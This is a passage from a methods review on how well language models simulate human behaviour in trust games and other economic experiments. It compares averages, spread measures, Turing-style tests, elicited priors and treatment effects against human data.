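No people played against these programs, so the results don't show which model behaves most like people. GPT-3.5-turbo's $4.9 would be close to the human amount if people send about half, but it sent almost the same amount to a program that returned everything and still sent $2.6 per round to one that returned nothing.

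Instructing o1-mini and o3-mini to maximise profit removed nearly all trust, even though sending everything would have earned the most. In one transcript, o1-mini treated the game as a single round and reasoned that a selfish trustee would keep the money. DeepSeek-R1 considered the same argument but chose to send a small amount first to see what came back. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports similarly low trust in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In one condition of its multi-round game, self-interested agents invested about 1% of their money and returned nothing. Simulated averages therefore depend heavily on the goal given in the prompt, and human participants usually receive no such instruction.

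### Whether the errors run in one direction

If models always sent or returned too much, researchers could correct for it. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists fifteen studies of language models in strategic games and calls the direction of the models' errors strikingly consistent. According to the paper, models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people.

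In the trust game, a trustor that is more cooperative than human participants sends more than they do, and one that is closer to equilibrium sends less. These errors are opposite, so a pattern that includes both can fit almost any result.

The list is also weaker evidence than it looks because, by Teo's own account, two of the fifteen studies had no human participants and a third measured how people play against language models. Only the 2024 study by Mei and colleagues includes a trust game. Teo records that study's models as more concerned for others than people are, but also quotes the study's finding that the models were on average statistically indistinguishable from a random human.

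Some of the other entries in Teo's table show different patterns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people, and Llama 3 cooperated less. For Kitadai and colleagues' ultimatum game, the table repeats their conclusion that models move towards the theoretical solution as their reasoning improves, although the most common offer stayed far above that solution. Polachek and colleagues, whom Teo does not include, found average offers both well below and well above the human average within a single game.

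*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that models resemble people in aggregate, but notes that in some studies they were more cooperative and altruistic. The trust game results only partly fit this pattern of generosity. GPT-4 with personas sent more than people did, and GPT-3.5 sent less. Trustees without personas returned more than people did in a single round, but two of the three returned less in the repeated game.

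Teo also argues that models and people differ because a model reproduces the textbook solution to a well-known game, while people can't do the full calculation and so depart from it. In a single-round trust game, the textbook solution is to send and return nothing, but Ou and colleagues' chatbots sent and returned money even without a persona. Teo's basic prediction therefore looks wrong for the trust game, although he would reject his theory only if the model's departures also followed human patterns.

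In practice, a researcher can't take the error found for one model, role or prompt and subtract it from the average of another.

### Why a matching average is weak evidence

Half the endowment is both close to the human average and the obvious compromise. Buyl and colleagues found that model trustors mostly invested nothing, everything or a simple fraction of their budget. A model that always sends $5 comes within $0.16 of the average in the original experiment without reproducing anything else about it. A model that picks a whole number from 0 to 10 at random also averages $5.

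The same problem affects Ou and colleagues' game, although a trustor there can't send exactly half. Random choices among 0, 4, 8 and 12 points average 6, which is half of 12. A model would therefore average near half whether it imitated people, compromised or chose at random.

Return ratios are a somewhat better test because the human average is not at the midpoint. A trustee who always splits the tripled money equally has a ratio of 0.50, above the meta-analysis average of 0.372, but one who always gives back what the trustor sent has a ratio of 0.33, which is close to that average. Many trustees in the original experiment returned almost nothing, so a model that always followed the second rule would come close to the average without reproducing their behavior.

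The result also depends on which human study the researcher chooses. GPT-4's $6.9 can look nearly perfect or more than $2 too high:

| Human reference | Average sent | GPT-4 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, fifth session, with a history | $7.00 | $0.1 lower |
| Reference used by Xie and colleagues | $5.97 | $0.9 higher |
| Original experiment, with a history | $5.36 | $1.5 higher |
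| Original experiment, without a history | $5.16 | $1.7 higher |
| Johnson and Mislin's working paper, $10 endowment | $5.09 | $1.8 higher |
| Montreal, first session, without a history | $4.67 | $2.2 higher |

Some of these comparisons are not fair. The personas saw no history of earlier play, but participants in the closest-matching reference did, which makes it one of the least suitable in the table. Even the references without a history differ by more than $1.

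The choice of human data matters just as much for trustees. Claude returned about a third more than the women in Ou and colleagues' human data, but its converted ratio of 0.38 almost equals the meta-analysis average. A researcher could therefore report the same simulated data as a clear failure or a close match. Guan and colleagues count an average ultimatum game offer of 41% as humanlike because many experiments find offers of 40% to 50%, but the people in the experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied offered less than half as much.

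A researcher can limit this freedom by choosing a human study with the same rules before running the simulation, and by stating in advance how large a gap would still count as a match. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to establish a match, because a large gap can go undetected when the human sample is small or noisy. The precision of the human study also limits how strict the test can be. The original experiment has a margin of about $1 either way, so it can't by itself show that a model is accurate to within 50 cents.

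## Comparing the spread and shape of choices

Two groups can send the same amount on average and still behave very differently. Suppose 100 people play the trust game: 20 send $0, 15 send $3, 30 send $5, 10 send $7 and 25 send $10. Their mean is $5.15 and their standard deviation is $3.50. In a simulation with 100 participants, 80 send $5 and 20 send $6. Their mean is nearly the same, at $5.20, but their standard deviation is only $0.40. None of the simulated participants sends $0 or the full $10, although 45 of the 100 people did one or the other.

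Simulated answers are underdispersed when they vary less than human answers. The numbers above are invented, but the problem is common. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make economic decisions, its answers varied about a quarter as much as people's.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the human one. In the example it is 0.40/3.50, or 0.11. A ratio of 1 means the two groups vary equally, but they may still have chosen different amounts.

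The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares cumulative shares. For each amount *a*, let *F*(*a*) be the share of people who sent *a* or less, and let *G*(*a*) be the same share for simulated participants. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

KS = maximum of |*F*(*a*) − *G*(*a*)| over all amounts *a*

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap and one lies entirely above the other.

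The Wasserstein distance adds up all the gaps instead of taking the largest. For whole-dollar amounts it is

W = $1 × the sum of |*F*(*a*) − *G*(*a*)| over all amounts *a*

The result is the smallest average amount, in dollars, by which the simulated choices would have to change to match the human distribution.

| Amount sent | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
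| People who sent this or less | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% | 35% | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Simulated participants | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 15 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 35 percentage points, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.35. The gaps add up to 255 points, so the Wasserstein distance is $2.55. The means differ by only $0.05 because the simulated amounts that are too high nearly cancel out those that are too low.

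Two other imaginary samples show that no single measure is enough. In one, half of the participants send $2 and half send $9. In the other, each participant sends a random whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10.

| Measure | 80 send $5, 20 send $6 | Half send $2, half send $9 | Random amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
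| Wasserstein distance | $2.55 | $2.05 | $0.69 |

The sample split between $2 and $9 has a perfect ratio of standard deviations, although none of the 100 people chose either amount. The random sample has the smallest distances of the three because people's choices were so scattered. A small distance therefore doesn't prove that a model has captured how people decide. It makes sense to report the score of random choices next to the model's score, and to plot both distributions.

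Human and simulated choices would differ somewhat by chance even if both samples came from the same population. With 100 people and 100 simulated participants, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would then exceed roughly 0.19 only about 5% of the time. With the 32 trustors of the original experiment and a very large simulated sample, that threshold is roughly 0.24. Running more simulated participants can't lower it further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

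The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how surprising one distribution is to someone who expected the other. If *p*(*a*) is the simulated share that sent *a* and *q*(*a*) is the human share, the divergence of the simulated distribution from the human one is

KL = the sum of *p*(*a*) × ln(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) over all amounts *a*

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the invented example it is infinite, because 20 simulated participants sent $6 and none of the people did. Researchers can avoid an infinite value by grouping amounts or fitting smooth curves, but the result then depends on the groups or curves they choose.

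The order of the two distributions also affects the divergence. With the simulated distribution first, as in the formula, the divergence is smaller when the simulated choices are too narrowly spread than when they are too widely spread by the same factor. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same centre, it is 0.32 if the simulated one is half as wide as the human one and 0.81 if it is twice as wide. Reversing the order swaps these two values.

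### Different people or different answers

Simulated variance combines differences between personas with differences between repeated answers by the same persona, so two silicon samples can have the same spread for different reasons. For example, the personas' average answers in one sample might have a standard deviation of $1.00 and each persona's repeated answers a standard deviation of $1.50, while in a second sample the two figures are swapped. The total spread is the same, but differences between personas account for 31% of the variance in the first sample and 69% in the second.

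A researcher who collects *k* answers from each persona can separate the two sources, but has to subtract the chance variation in the observed averages:

variance between personas = variance of the observed averages − (variance within a persona ÷ *k*)

Suppose each persona answers ten times, the personas' average answers have a standard deviation of $1.11, and the answers within each persona have a standard deviation of $1.50. The variance between personas, after removing the noise within them, is then 1.11² − 1.50²/10, or about 1.0, which gives a standard deviation of about $1.00.

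A human experiment in which each person decides once can't separate lasting differences between people from chance variation. Some of the human spread may come from people who would choose differently on another day. But a cautious person will tend to be cautious in other games and in later rounds, whereas a simulated participant who sent $2 only because of a random draw may send $8 the next time.

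Raising the temperature makes each persona's answers less predictable but gives no persona a new motive or history, so it doesn't create different kinds of people. It can't easily reproduce the shape of human choices either. As the temperature rises, a model that favours $5 moves towards choosing at random, and random whole-dollar choices from $0 to $10 have a standard deviation of $3.16. A model whose answers have a single peak at $5 can't exceed that at any temperature, but the 100 people in the example had a standard deviation of $3.50. Their choices also clustered at $0, $5 and $10, and raising the temperature flattens the model's single peak without creating new ones.

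Differences between personas can produce such a pattern even when each persona sends nearly the same amount every time. If a quarter of them send about $0, half about $5 and a quarter about $10, each with a standard deviation of only $0.40, the whole sample has a standard deviation of $3.56.

### A test that a typical answer can pass

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) compared two versions of ChatGPT with people in six games, including the trust game. Each chatbot played each role 30 times in separate sessions. The human data came from 88,595 players, mostly college and high school students, on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments.

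The distribution of human choices usually had several peaks. The chatbots' choices were more concentrated, especially those of ChatGPT-4, which always gave exactly half in the dictator game. Many human trustees returned nothing, but neither chatbot ever did. In a University of Michigan article about the study, Wadley describes the chatbot's preferences as "much narrower than the human distribution".

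Mei and colleagues argue that each chatbot resembles one person answering many times, so its narrow spread isn't a failure and shouldn't be compared with the spread across thousands of people. That is reasonable when the aim is to study the chatbot itself, but it doesn't help a researcher who treats 30 answers as 30 different people and so relies on them to vary as people do.

Their main test compares one choice by the chatbot with one by a random human, and whichever is more common among people counts as more human. ChatGPT-4 beat the random human in five of the eight roles and on average, while ChatGPT-3 won in only two and lost on average.

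Applying the test to the invented example shows what it rewards:

| Compared with a random person | Looks more human | Tie | Looks less human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another random person | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 80 send $5, 20 send $6 | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Everyone sends $5 | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The most common human choice is $5, so a simulated participant that always sends $5 never loses. It ties with the 30 people who also sent $5 and beats the other 70. Real people do worse because many make less common choices. A silicon sample that reproduced the human distribution perfectly would also score only 39%, so the test would rank it below a sample with no variation.

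Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chatbot which always makes the most common human choice would win or tie every time. They also describe an alternative in which the judge knows how the chatbot plays. This judge would recognise the always-$5 chatbot whenever the human sent a different amount, which is 70% of the time in the example. They preferred the simpler version because Turing's original judge had no such knowledge.

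The trust game results fit this explanation. ChatGPT-4 did at least as well as a random human as trustee, but worse as trustor. It usually sent half, while the people on MobLab tended towards the extremes. In the original Minnesota experiment, half ($5) was the most common amount sent, so a model that always sent half could not have lost to a random human. Whether a model with little variation in its choices passes therefore depends on which choice is most common among humans.

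Conversation tests raise a similar problem. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, judges identified GPT-4.5 with a persona as human significantly more often than they identified real people as human. The paper attributes this to the test measuring how well a participant fits the judge's idea of a human. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* argues that passing as one person is little evidence of which people a model can simulate.

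### Recovering a distribution of expected returns

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* compares whole distributions instead of single choices. Siyu Yan, Lusha Zhu and Jian-Qiao Zhu asked what return ratio a model expects from trustees before seeing any evidence, and how certain this expectation is.

They start from a Beta–Binomial model, which treats the return ratio *r* as the chance that a trustee gives back any one dollar. The amount returned out of $15 then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 15 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *r*. The initial belief about *r*, or prior, is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it narrows as α + β grows. After seeing some transactions, a perfectly consistent reasoner would add the dollars returned to α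 and the dollars kept to β.

A language model's prior can't be read off directly, so the researchers used a procedure called iterated in-context learning:

1. Start with a return ratio, such as 0.6.
2. Generate five transactions in which trustors send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 and each trustee returns a random amount based on that ratio.
3. Show the model these transactions and ask what fraction the trustee will return in a new one.
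4. Use the answer as the new return ratio, discard the old transactions and repeat from step 2.

The starting ratio loses its influence because each answer combines the five transactions with the model's prior. If the prior has α = 6.3 and β = 10.7, its mean is about 0.37. The five trustees receive $75 in total and, at a ratio of 0.6, return about $45. The updated estimate is (6.3 + 45)/(17 + 75), or 0.56. Each repetition removes about 18% of the remaining gap between the estimate and 0.37. After 20 repetitions, less than 2% of the gap is left, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior and random variation.

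Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, all at temperature 1. They ran 30 chains from each of nine starting ratios from 0.1 to 0.9, giving 270 chains per model. Each chain had 30 repetitions and typically stabilised within 20.

The human curve used for comparison comes from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis and has a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114. GPT-4.1's distribution was closest to this curve, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast gave expected returns below the human average. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B produced distributions with two peaks instead of one.

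A divergence of 0.130 is fairly small but not negligible. If both curves were bell-shaped and equally wide, it would correspond to a difference in means of about 0.06. If they had the same mean, it would correspond to a simulated curve about a third narrower than the human one.

The researchers also checked whether the prior they had recovered from GPT-4.1 predicts how much the model itself returns. They had it play the trustee after seeing one earlier transaction, and compared its decisions with predictions from three priors. The recovered prior predicted best, with a typical error of 0.119, though this was only slightly better than the human curve's 0.127. A prior that treats all ratios as equally likely had a typical error of 0.161.

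The recovered curves may be narrower than the model's prior. The procedure recovers the full prior only if the model answers with a random draw from its updated belief, but the prompt asks for a single prediction, so a model might give its best estimate instead. The prior in the example above, which has a standard deviation of 0.114, would then produce final answers with a standard deviation of only about 0.08.

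The coin-toss assumption is also unrealistic for individual trustees. At a return ratio of 0.372, a trustee who received $15 would keep everything less than once in a thousand games, but real trustees often keep everything. Yan and colleagues note that the model would need to be more complex if the ratio changes with the amount sent or from one interaction to the next.

### Whether the human curve describes individuals

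The standard deviation of 0.114 very probably describes variation between studies, since Johnson and Mislin used only study averages in their working paper. If it described variation between individual trustees, a Beta distribution with this standard deviation and a mean of 0.372 would imply that only about 3% of trustees return one sixth or less of what they receive. Of the 28 trustees in the original Minnesota experiment who received more than $3, 12 returned nothing or $1. All 12 had received at least $6, so 43% of the 28 returned one sixth or less. The sample is small, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. The distribution therefore describes individual trustees poorly, at least in that experiment.

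GPT-4.1's close match to the study averages therefore doesn't show that simulated trustees would vary as much as real ones. Even a model that reproduced the 0.114 curve exactly would be too uniform. If individual return ratios follow a Beta distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, a plausible figure for the original experiment, that model would have a divergence of about 0.56 from the distribution of individuals. This is more than four times the 0.130 reported for GPT-4.1.

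The ranking of the models could also change. The Minnesota trustees were divided, so the models with two peaks might match individuals' choices better than a comparison with the smooth curve of study averages suggests. Checking this would require individual return ratios from a human experiment with the same rules.

The comparison with study averages still has some value because five different pairs share a single return ratio in each repetition, so *r* describes a group of trustees more naturally than one person. If *r* is read as a group average, GPT-4.1 estimates fairly accurately the average return in a typical experiment and how much that average varies. This supports using the model to predict a new experiment's average, but gives weaker support for using it as a stand-in for human trustees, as Yan and colleagues do in a later experiment with different kinds of trustor.

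### Why simulated answers are too similar

One likely cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model that only continues text to act as an assistant that follows requests. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 human data sets, including surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The models had to predict what share of a described group would choose each option.

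The score is based on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the human and predicted shares. For a single question it is

score = 100 × (1 − the model's distance from the human answers ÷ the distance of equal shares from the human answers)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same share scores 0. In the invented trust game, the silicon sample has a total variation distance of 0.70 from the people, while equal shares for all eleven amounts have a distance of 0.55. The silicon sample would therefore score about −28, even though its mean is nearly perfect. Total variation distance counts $5 and $6 as being as different as $0 and $10, so it is useful to report the Wasserstein distance as well when the choices are amounts of money.

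The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before the answer did not help. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Instruction tuning improved predictions when most people agreed and worsened them when people's answers were diverse. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, which makes models better at following the instruction to simulate a group but also concentrates their predictions on fewer answers. The trust game probably belongs with the diverse questions, because the amounts sent in the original experiment varied widely.

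How a researcher asks for the answer also matters. Hu and colleagues had the tuned models state a percentage for each option, because this worked much better than using the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. A researcher could ask a model how many of 100 people would choose each amount and then draw a sample from its reply. The sample might have a more realistic spread, but it would contain no individual personas whose choices the researcher could follow from one game to another.

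*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a 2026 working draft by Po Han Teo, gives reason to doubt that instruction tuning fully explains why models' choices are so uniform. Teo ran 360 combinations of settings with the Qwen 2.5 family of models in a public goods game, where four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Tuned models contributed more in the first round than untuned ones, but their contributions varied just as much. Larger models' contributions varied slightly more than those of smaller models, contrary to the common view that more capable models give more uniform answers. The models were fairly small and played a different game, so the results may not carry over to the trust game.

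Higher temperatures widened the spread of choices in Teo's experiment, but only around a single peak. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from human contributions was between 0.40 and 0.52 for every model size. Teo also ran a beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3, with almost no variation.

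### Mixing models and personas

If the missing variation is between people, a natural remedy is to vary the simulated participants. Teo pooled answers from different combinations of settings and found that their relative dispersion rose from 0.109 for a single combination to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. The pooled sample therefore had about 90% of the human spread, up from 55%. A similar spread doesn't establish that the choices had the right shape, as the example of a sample divided between $2 and $9 shows. Differences in model size or temperature also have no obvious counterpart among people, so they may produce a realistic spread without reflecting why people's choices differ.

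Giving a model different personas can make its answers cluster around different values. Mei and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for the smallest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game. It mostly accepted as little as $1 out of $100 when told to play a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 when told to play a legislator. People's answers were also spread between low demands and an equal split, so a mixture of such personas could resemble them more closely than either persona alone. But strong personas can also exaggerate the differences between people. In Ou and colleagues' trust game, selfish and unselfish personas differed far more in how much they returned than selfish and unselfish women did.

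The harder problem is deciding how many of each persona or model to include. A researcher with one persona who sends nothing, one who sends half and so on could choose proportions that reproduce any human distribution exactly. All the distances in this section would then be zero, but the simulation would only reproduce the data used to build it. Mixing models raises the same problem. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 give different estimates of the returns, and nothing about the models indicates what share of the population each should represent.

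The proportions need to come from data other than the results the simulation is meant to match. A researcher could take them from a census or survey, or fit them to one human experiment and keep them fixed for another. For example, the researcher could choose weights that match the amounts sent in one study, then test them on the return ratios from that study or on the amounts sent in a second study with different participants. If the distances stay small on this other data, and are clearly smaller than those for random choices, the mixture reproduces more than the histogram it was fitted to.

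## Checking treatment effects and unfamiliar versions of the game

Researchers usually run experiments to find out what changes people's behaviour. A treatment effect is the difference in behaviour caused by changing one feature of the game, so a simulation should reproduce its direction and approximate size. A model that always sends $5 nearly matches the average in the original trust game, but its treatment effect is zero because it would also send $5 to a trustee who could return nothing.

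A model can also get the averages wrong but the treatment effect right. If it sends $1 too much in both versions of a game, the errors cancel out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. Researchers therefore need to compare averages and treatment effects with human data separately.

### GPT-4 in paired games

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie and colleagues compared games that differ in a single rule. One pair is the trust game and a dictator game in which the experimenter still triples the amount sent, but the other player can't return any of it. Money sent in the dictator game is a gift, so the extra amount people send in the trust game shows how much they give in the hope of getting something back.

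In James Cox's 2004 study, which supplies the human figures, people sent an average of $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game, where the other player can't repay them. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.9 and $6.3. Both sent more when repayment was possible, but GPT-4's increase of $0.6 was a quarter of the human increase of $2.4.

GPT-4 sent $0.9 more than people in the trust game and $2.7 more in the dictator game. Its trust game average is fairly close to the human one only because two errors partly offset each other. It gives far more than people do when the recipient can't send anything back, but increases that amount by far less than they do when repayment is possible.

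Both gaps are uncertain. Xie and colleagues report one-tailed p-values of 0.05 for GPT-4 and 0.01 for people. A one-tailed test looks only for a difference in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would give GPT-4 a p-value of about 0.10. Calculated from these rounded p-values, the 95% confidence intervals are about −$0.1 to $1.3 for GPT-4's gap and $0.4 to $4.4 for the human gap. GPT-4's reaction is probably too weak, but the human estimate is too imprecise to show by how much. Solving this problem would take a larger human study rather than more simulated participants.

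Another pair of games compares trusting a person with taking a gamble. The trustor can keep a fixed sum or take a risk that pays off with a probability of 46%. In one version, success depends on another player, and in the other it depends on a lottery. Although the odds are identical, 54% of people took the risk with a person and only 29% with the lottery. For GPT-4 the figures were 72% and 21%. This time GPT-4's reaction was twice as strong as the human one:

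| Comparison | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4's effect ÷ human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game minus dictator game | $2.4 | $0.6 | 0.25 |
| Trusting a person minus gambling | 25 points | 51 points | 2.0 |

With 53 personas in each version, chance could move GPT-4's 51 points to between about 35 and 67, and that whole range is above the human figure. The two errors are in opposite directions, so no single correction factor would fix both.

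Errors of this size matter when a researcher uses a simulation to plan a human experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If the simulated effect is a quarter of the true one, the researcher will recruit 16 times as many people as needed. If it is twice the true one, the researcher will recruit only a quarter of the people needed and may well miss the effect.

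### Risk and repeated play

Xie and colleagues also tested how personas react to risk. If the trustor refuses to trust, both players receive $10. If the trustor trusts and the trustee reciprocates, both receive $15. If the trustee doesn't reciprocate, the trustor receives $8 and the trustee $22. The researchers varied the probability *p* of the good outcome and recorded the share of trustors who trusted. In a companion game with the same payoffs, chance rather than the trustee decided the outcome.

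As *p* rose, more people and more GPT-4 personas trusted, while Vicuna-13b showed no such rise. Of all the models, GPT-4's curves looked the most like the human ones. But a rising curve alone is weak evidence of humanlike behaviour, because a trustor who cares only about average earnings would also produce one. That trustor compares 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) with 10 and trusts whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%, so the curve jumps from 0% to 100% at that point. A stricter comparison would measure the distance between the human and simulated curves at each value of *p*, and check whether the gap between the trustee version and the chance version is the same size in both.

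For repeated play, Xie and colleagues looked for three patterns that they saw in 16 human groups. They then counted how many of 16 simulated pairs showed each one:

| Pattern | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee usually returns more than the trustor sent | 14 | 10 |
| The return ratio stays stable, except in the last round | 14 | 9 |
| Amounts don't fluctuate often from round to round | 16 | 7 |

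GPT-4 did clearly better than GPT-3.5. But a trustor who sends $5 in every round and a trustee who always returns $7 would show all three patterns without reacting to each other. In Ou and colleagues' repeated game, ChatGPT-4's trustors barely reacted to what they got back. The two sets of results are compatible, because stable behaviour can come from steady reciprocity or from ignoring the other player.

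Most models sent more when the prompt described the trustee as a human rather than a language model, with a difference of $1.24 for Vicuna-33b. Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis found a roughly similar pattern in people, who send less to a simulated counterpart.

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 shows "high behavioral alignment" with people, which they define as similarity in the factors that influence behaviour, how behaviour develops over time, and the reasoning behind it. GPT-4 does well under that definition because it reacted in the same direction as people in every comparison. But reactions can meet the definition without being the same size as people's, and neither of the two effects that can be measured here was. The evidence supports using GPT-4 to guess whether a change will raise or lower trust, but not to estimate by how much.

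### A benchmark of twelve classic experiments

Two effects from one model are a small sample. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests many more effects with HumanStudy-Bench, a platform that reruns published human experiments on language models. Its 12 studies cover individual judgement, strategic games and social psychology, and include the trust game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe.

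The researchers tested 10 models with four versions of the prompt. The first did not describe a participant, and the second told the model to act as a human participant. The third added details such as age and occupation, and the fourth added a life story. The researchers simulated 6,588 participants for each combination of model and prompt, at temperature 1.

Two scores summarise the results. The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the researchers calculate a Bayes factor Λ, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, the probability that the effect exists is

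π = Λ ÷ (1 + Λ)

They then divide this probability between a positive and a negative effect. With *h* for humans and *a* for the simulated participants, or agents, the score is

PAS = π(*h*, positive) × π(*a*, positive) + π(*h*, negative) × π(*a*, negative) + π(*h*, none) × π(*a*, none)

This is the probability that the human and model data come from the same one of the three situations. An earlier report on the platform, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), gives an example in which the human data make an effect almost certain but the model's data give it a probability of 0.13, so the score is about 0.13. The report prints 0.20, which doesn't follow from its formula. If the human data are inconclusive, every model gets a middling score, so the test can't separate good simulations from bad ones.

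The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) compares the sizes of the effects. It is

ECS = ρ × *C* = 1 − MSE ÷ *V*

Here ρ is the correlation between human and simulated effects, and *C* is a factor of at most 1 that falls when the simulated effects differ from the human effects in average or spread. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of effects, and *V* is the value MSE would have if the two sets were uncorrelated. The score is 1 when the two sets match exactly.

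Suppose three human effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, and a model doubles each to 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The correlation is 1, but the mean squared difference is 0.31 and *V* is 0.55, so the ECS is only 0.44.

The best ECS was 0.292, from GPT-5 Nano with the instruction to act as a human participant. Its effects had roughly the right average and spread (*C* was about 0.96), but the correlation was only about 0.30, so the large and small effects mostly occurred in the wrong experiments. Random variation in the human data doesn't explain the low score. When Liu and colleagues simulated exact replications with the original sample sizes, the replications scored 0.972 on ECS and 0.848 on PAS, while the best PAS of any model was 0.589.

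When the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Among the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Combining these figures suggests that only about a quarter of the simulated results matched the human effect in direction and were within a factor of two of its size.

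Overestimates were more common than underestimates, and underdispersion may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues compare standardised effects, which divide the difference between two conditions by the spread of answers within them. A $0.60 gap is a standardised effect of 0.2 if the standard deviation is $3.00, but 0.6 if it is $1.00. A model whose answers are too similar can therefore overestimate the standardised effect even when its gap in dollars is right. For the trust game, both the dollar gap and the standardised effect are worth reporting.

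Describing the simulated participants in more detail had little effect on average. Telling the model to act as a human lowered the PAS by 0.017, adding demographic details raised it by 0.034, and adding a life story lowered it by 0.007. All three changes are so small that they could be due to the choice of studies. Individual findings shifted more than these averages, with the same life stories improving the match for some and worsening it for others.

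HumanStudy-Bench provides less information about the trust game itself. As in the original experiment, one group of simulated participants plays the standard version and another first sees the results of an earlier session. Four of the 45 hypotheses that count towards the scores come from the trust game study. But the published tables combine its results with those of three other strategic studies, so they don't show how well any model did in the trust game. The PAS for the four studies together ranged from 0.19 to 0.65, depending on the model and version.

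The human benchmark for social history is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues cite the replication by Jiang and colleagues as supporting evidence, although its two sites gave opposite results. A model that shows no effect of social history could lose points for failing to reproduce an effect that people don't reliably show either.

### Why other tests find accurate predictions

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They then had GPT-4 simulate the answers in each condition and calculated the treatment effects from those answers. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as combined human forecasts did. The earlier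 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

Part of the conflict with HumanStudy-Bench comes from the use of different measures. A correlation shows whether a model ranks effects correctly, and it stays the same if the model doubles every effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects, which the ECS penalises. The three invented effects above would score perfectly on correlation but poorly on the ECS.

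But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the correlation was only about 0.30 for the model with the best ECS. The kind of experiment probably matters too. In a typical survey experiment, people read a text and state an opinion, and language models have seen a lot of text in which people do that. HumanStudy-Bench relies more on games, probability judgements and errors of reasoning. The models also differ, and the ten in HumanStudy-Bench include several small, inexpensive ones.

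GPT-4 was also less accurate on a second collection that Ashokkumar and colleagues examined, made up of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though its correlations were still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, often with the same goal. Ranking many interventions that encourage the same behaviour is harder than telling a strong intervention in one field from a weak one in another.

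A trust game experiment resembles the harder tasks because the researcher usually wants to know how one change affects a single outcome, not how hundreds of unrelated effects compare. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, cite a simulation of 11 behavioural economics experiments that predicted individuals' answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects, close to the share in HumanStudy-Bench. Researchers could reasonably simulate many changes to the trust game's instructions, pick the few with the largest predicted effects, and measure those with people.

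### What the model fills in

Gui and Toubia identify a cause of wrong treatment effects that better models may not remove. In a human experiment, random assignment ensures that the groups differ, apart from chance, only in the treatment. Only the prompt describes a simulated participant, so the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. If changing the treatment also changes what the model fills in, the two conditions differ in more than the treatment.

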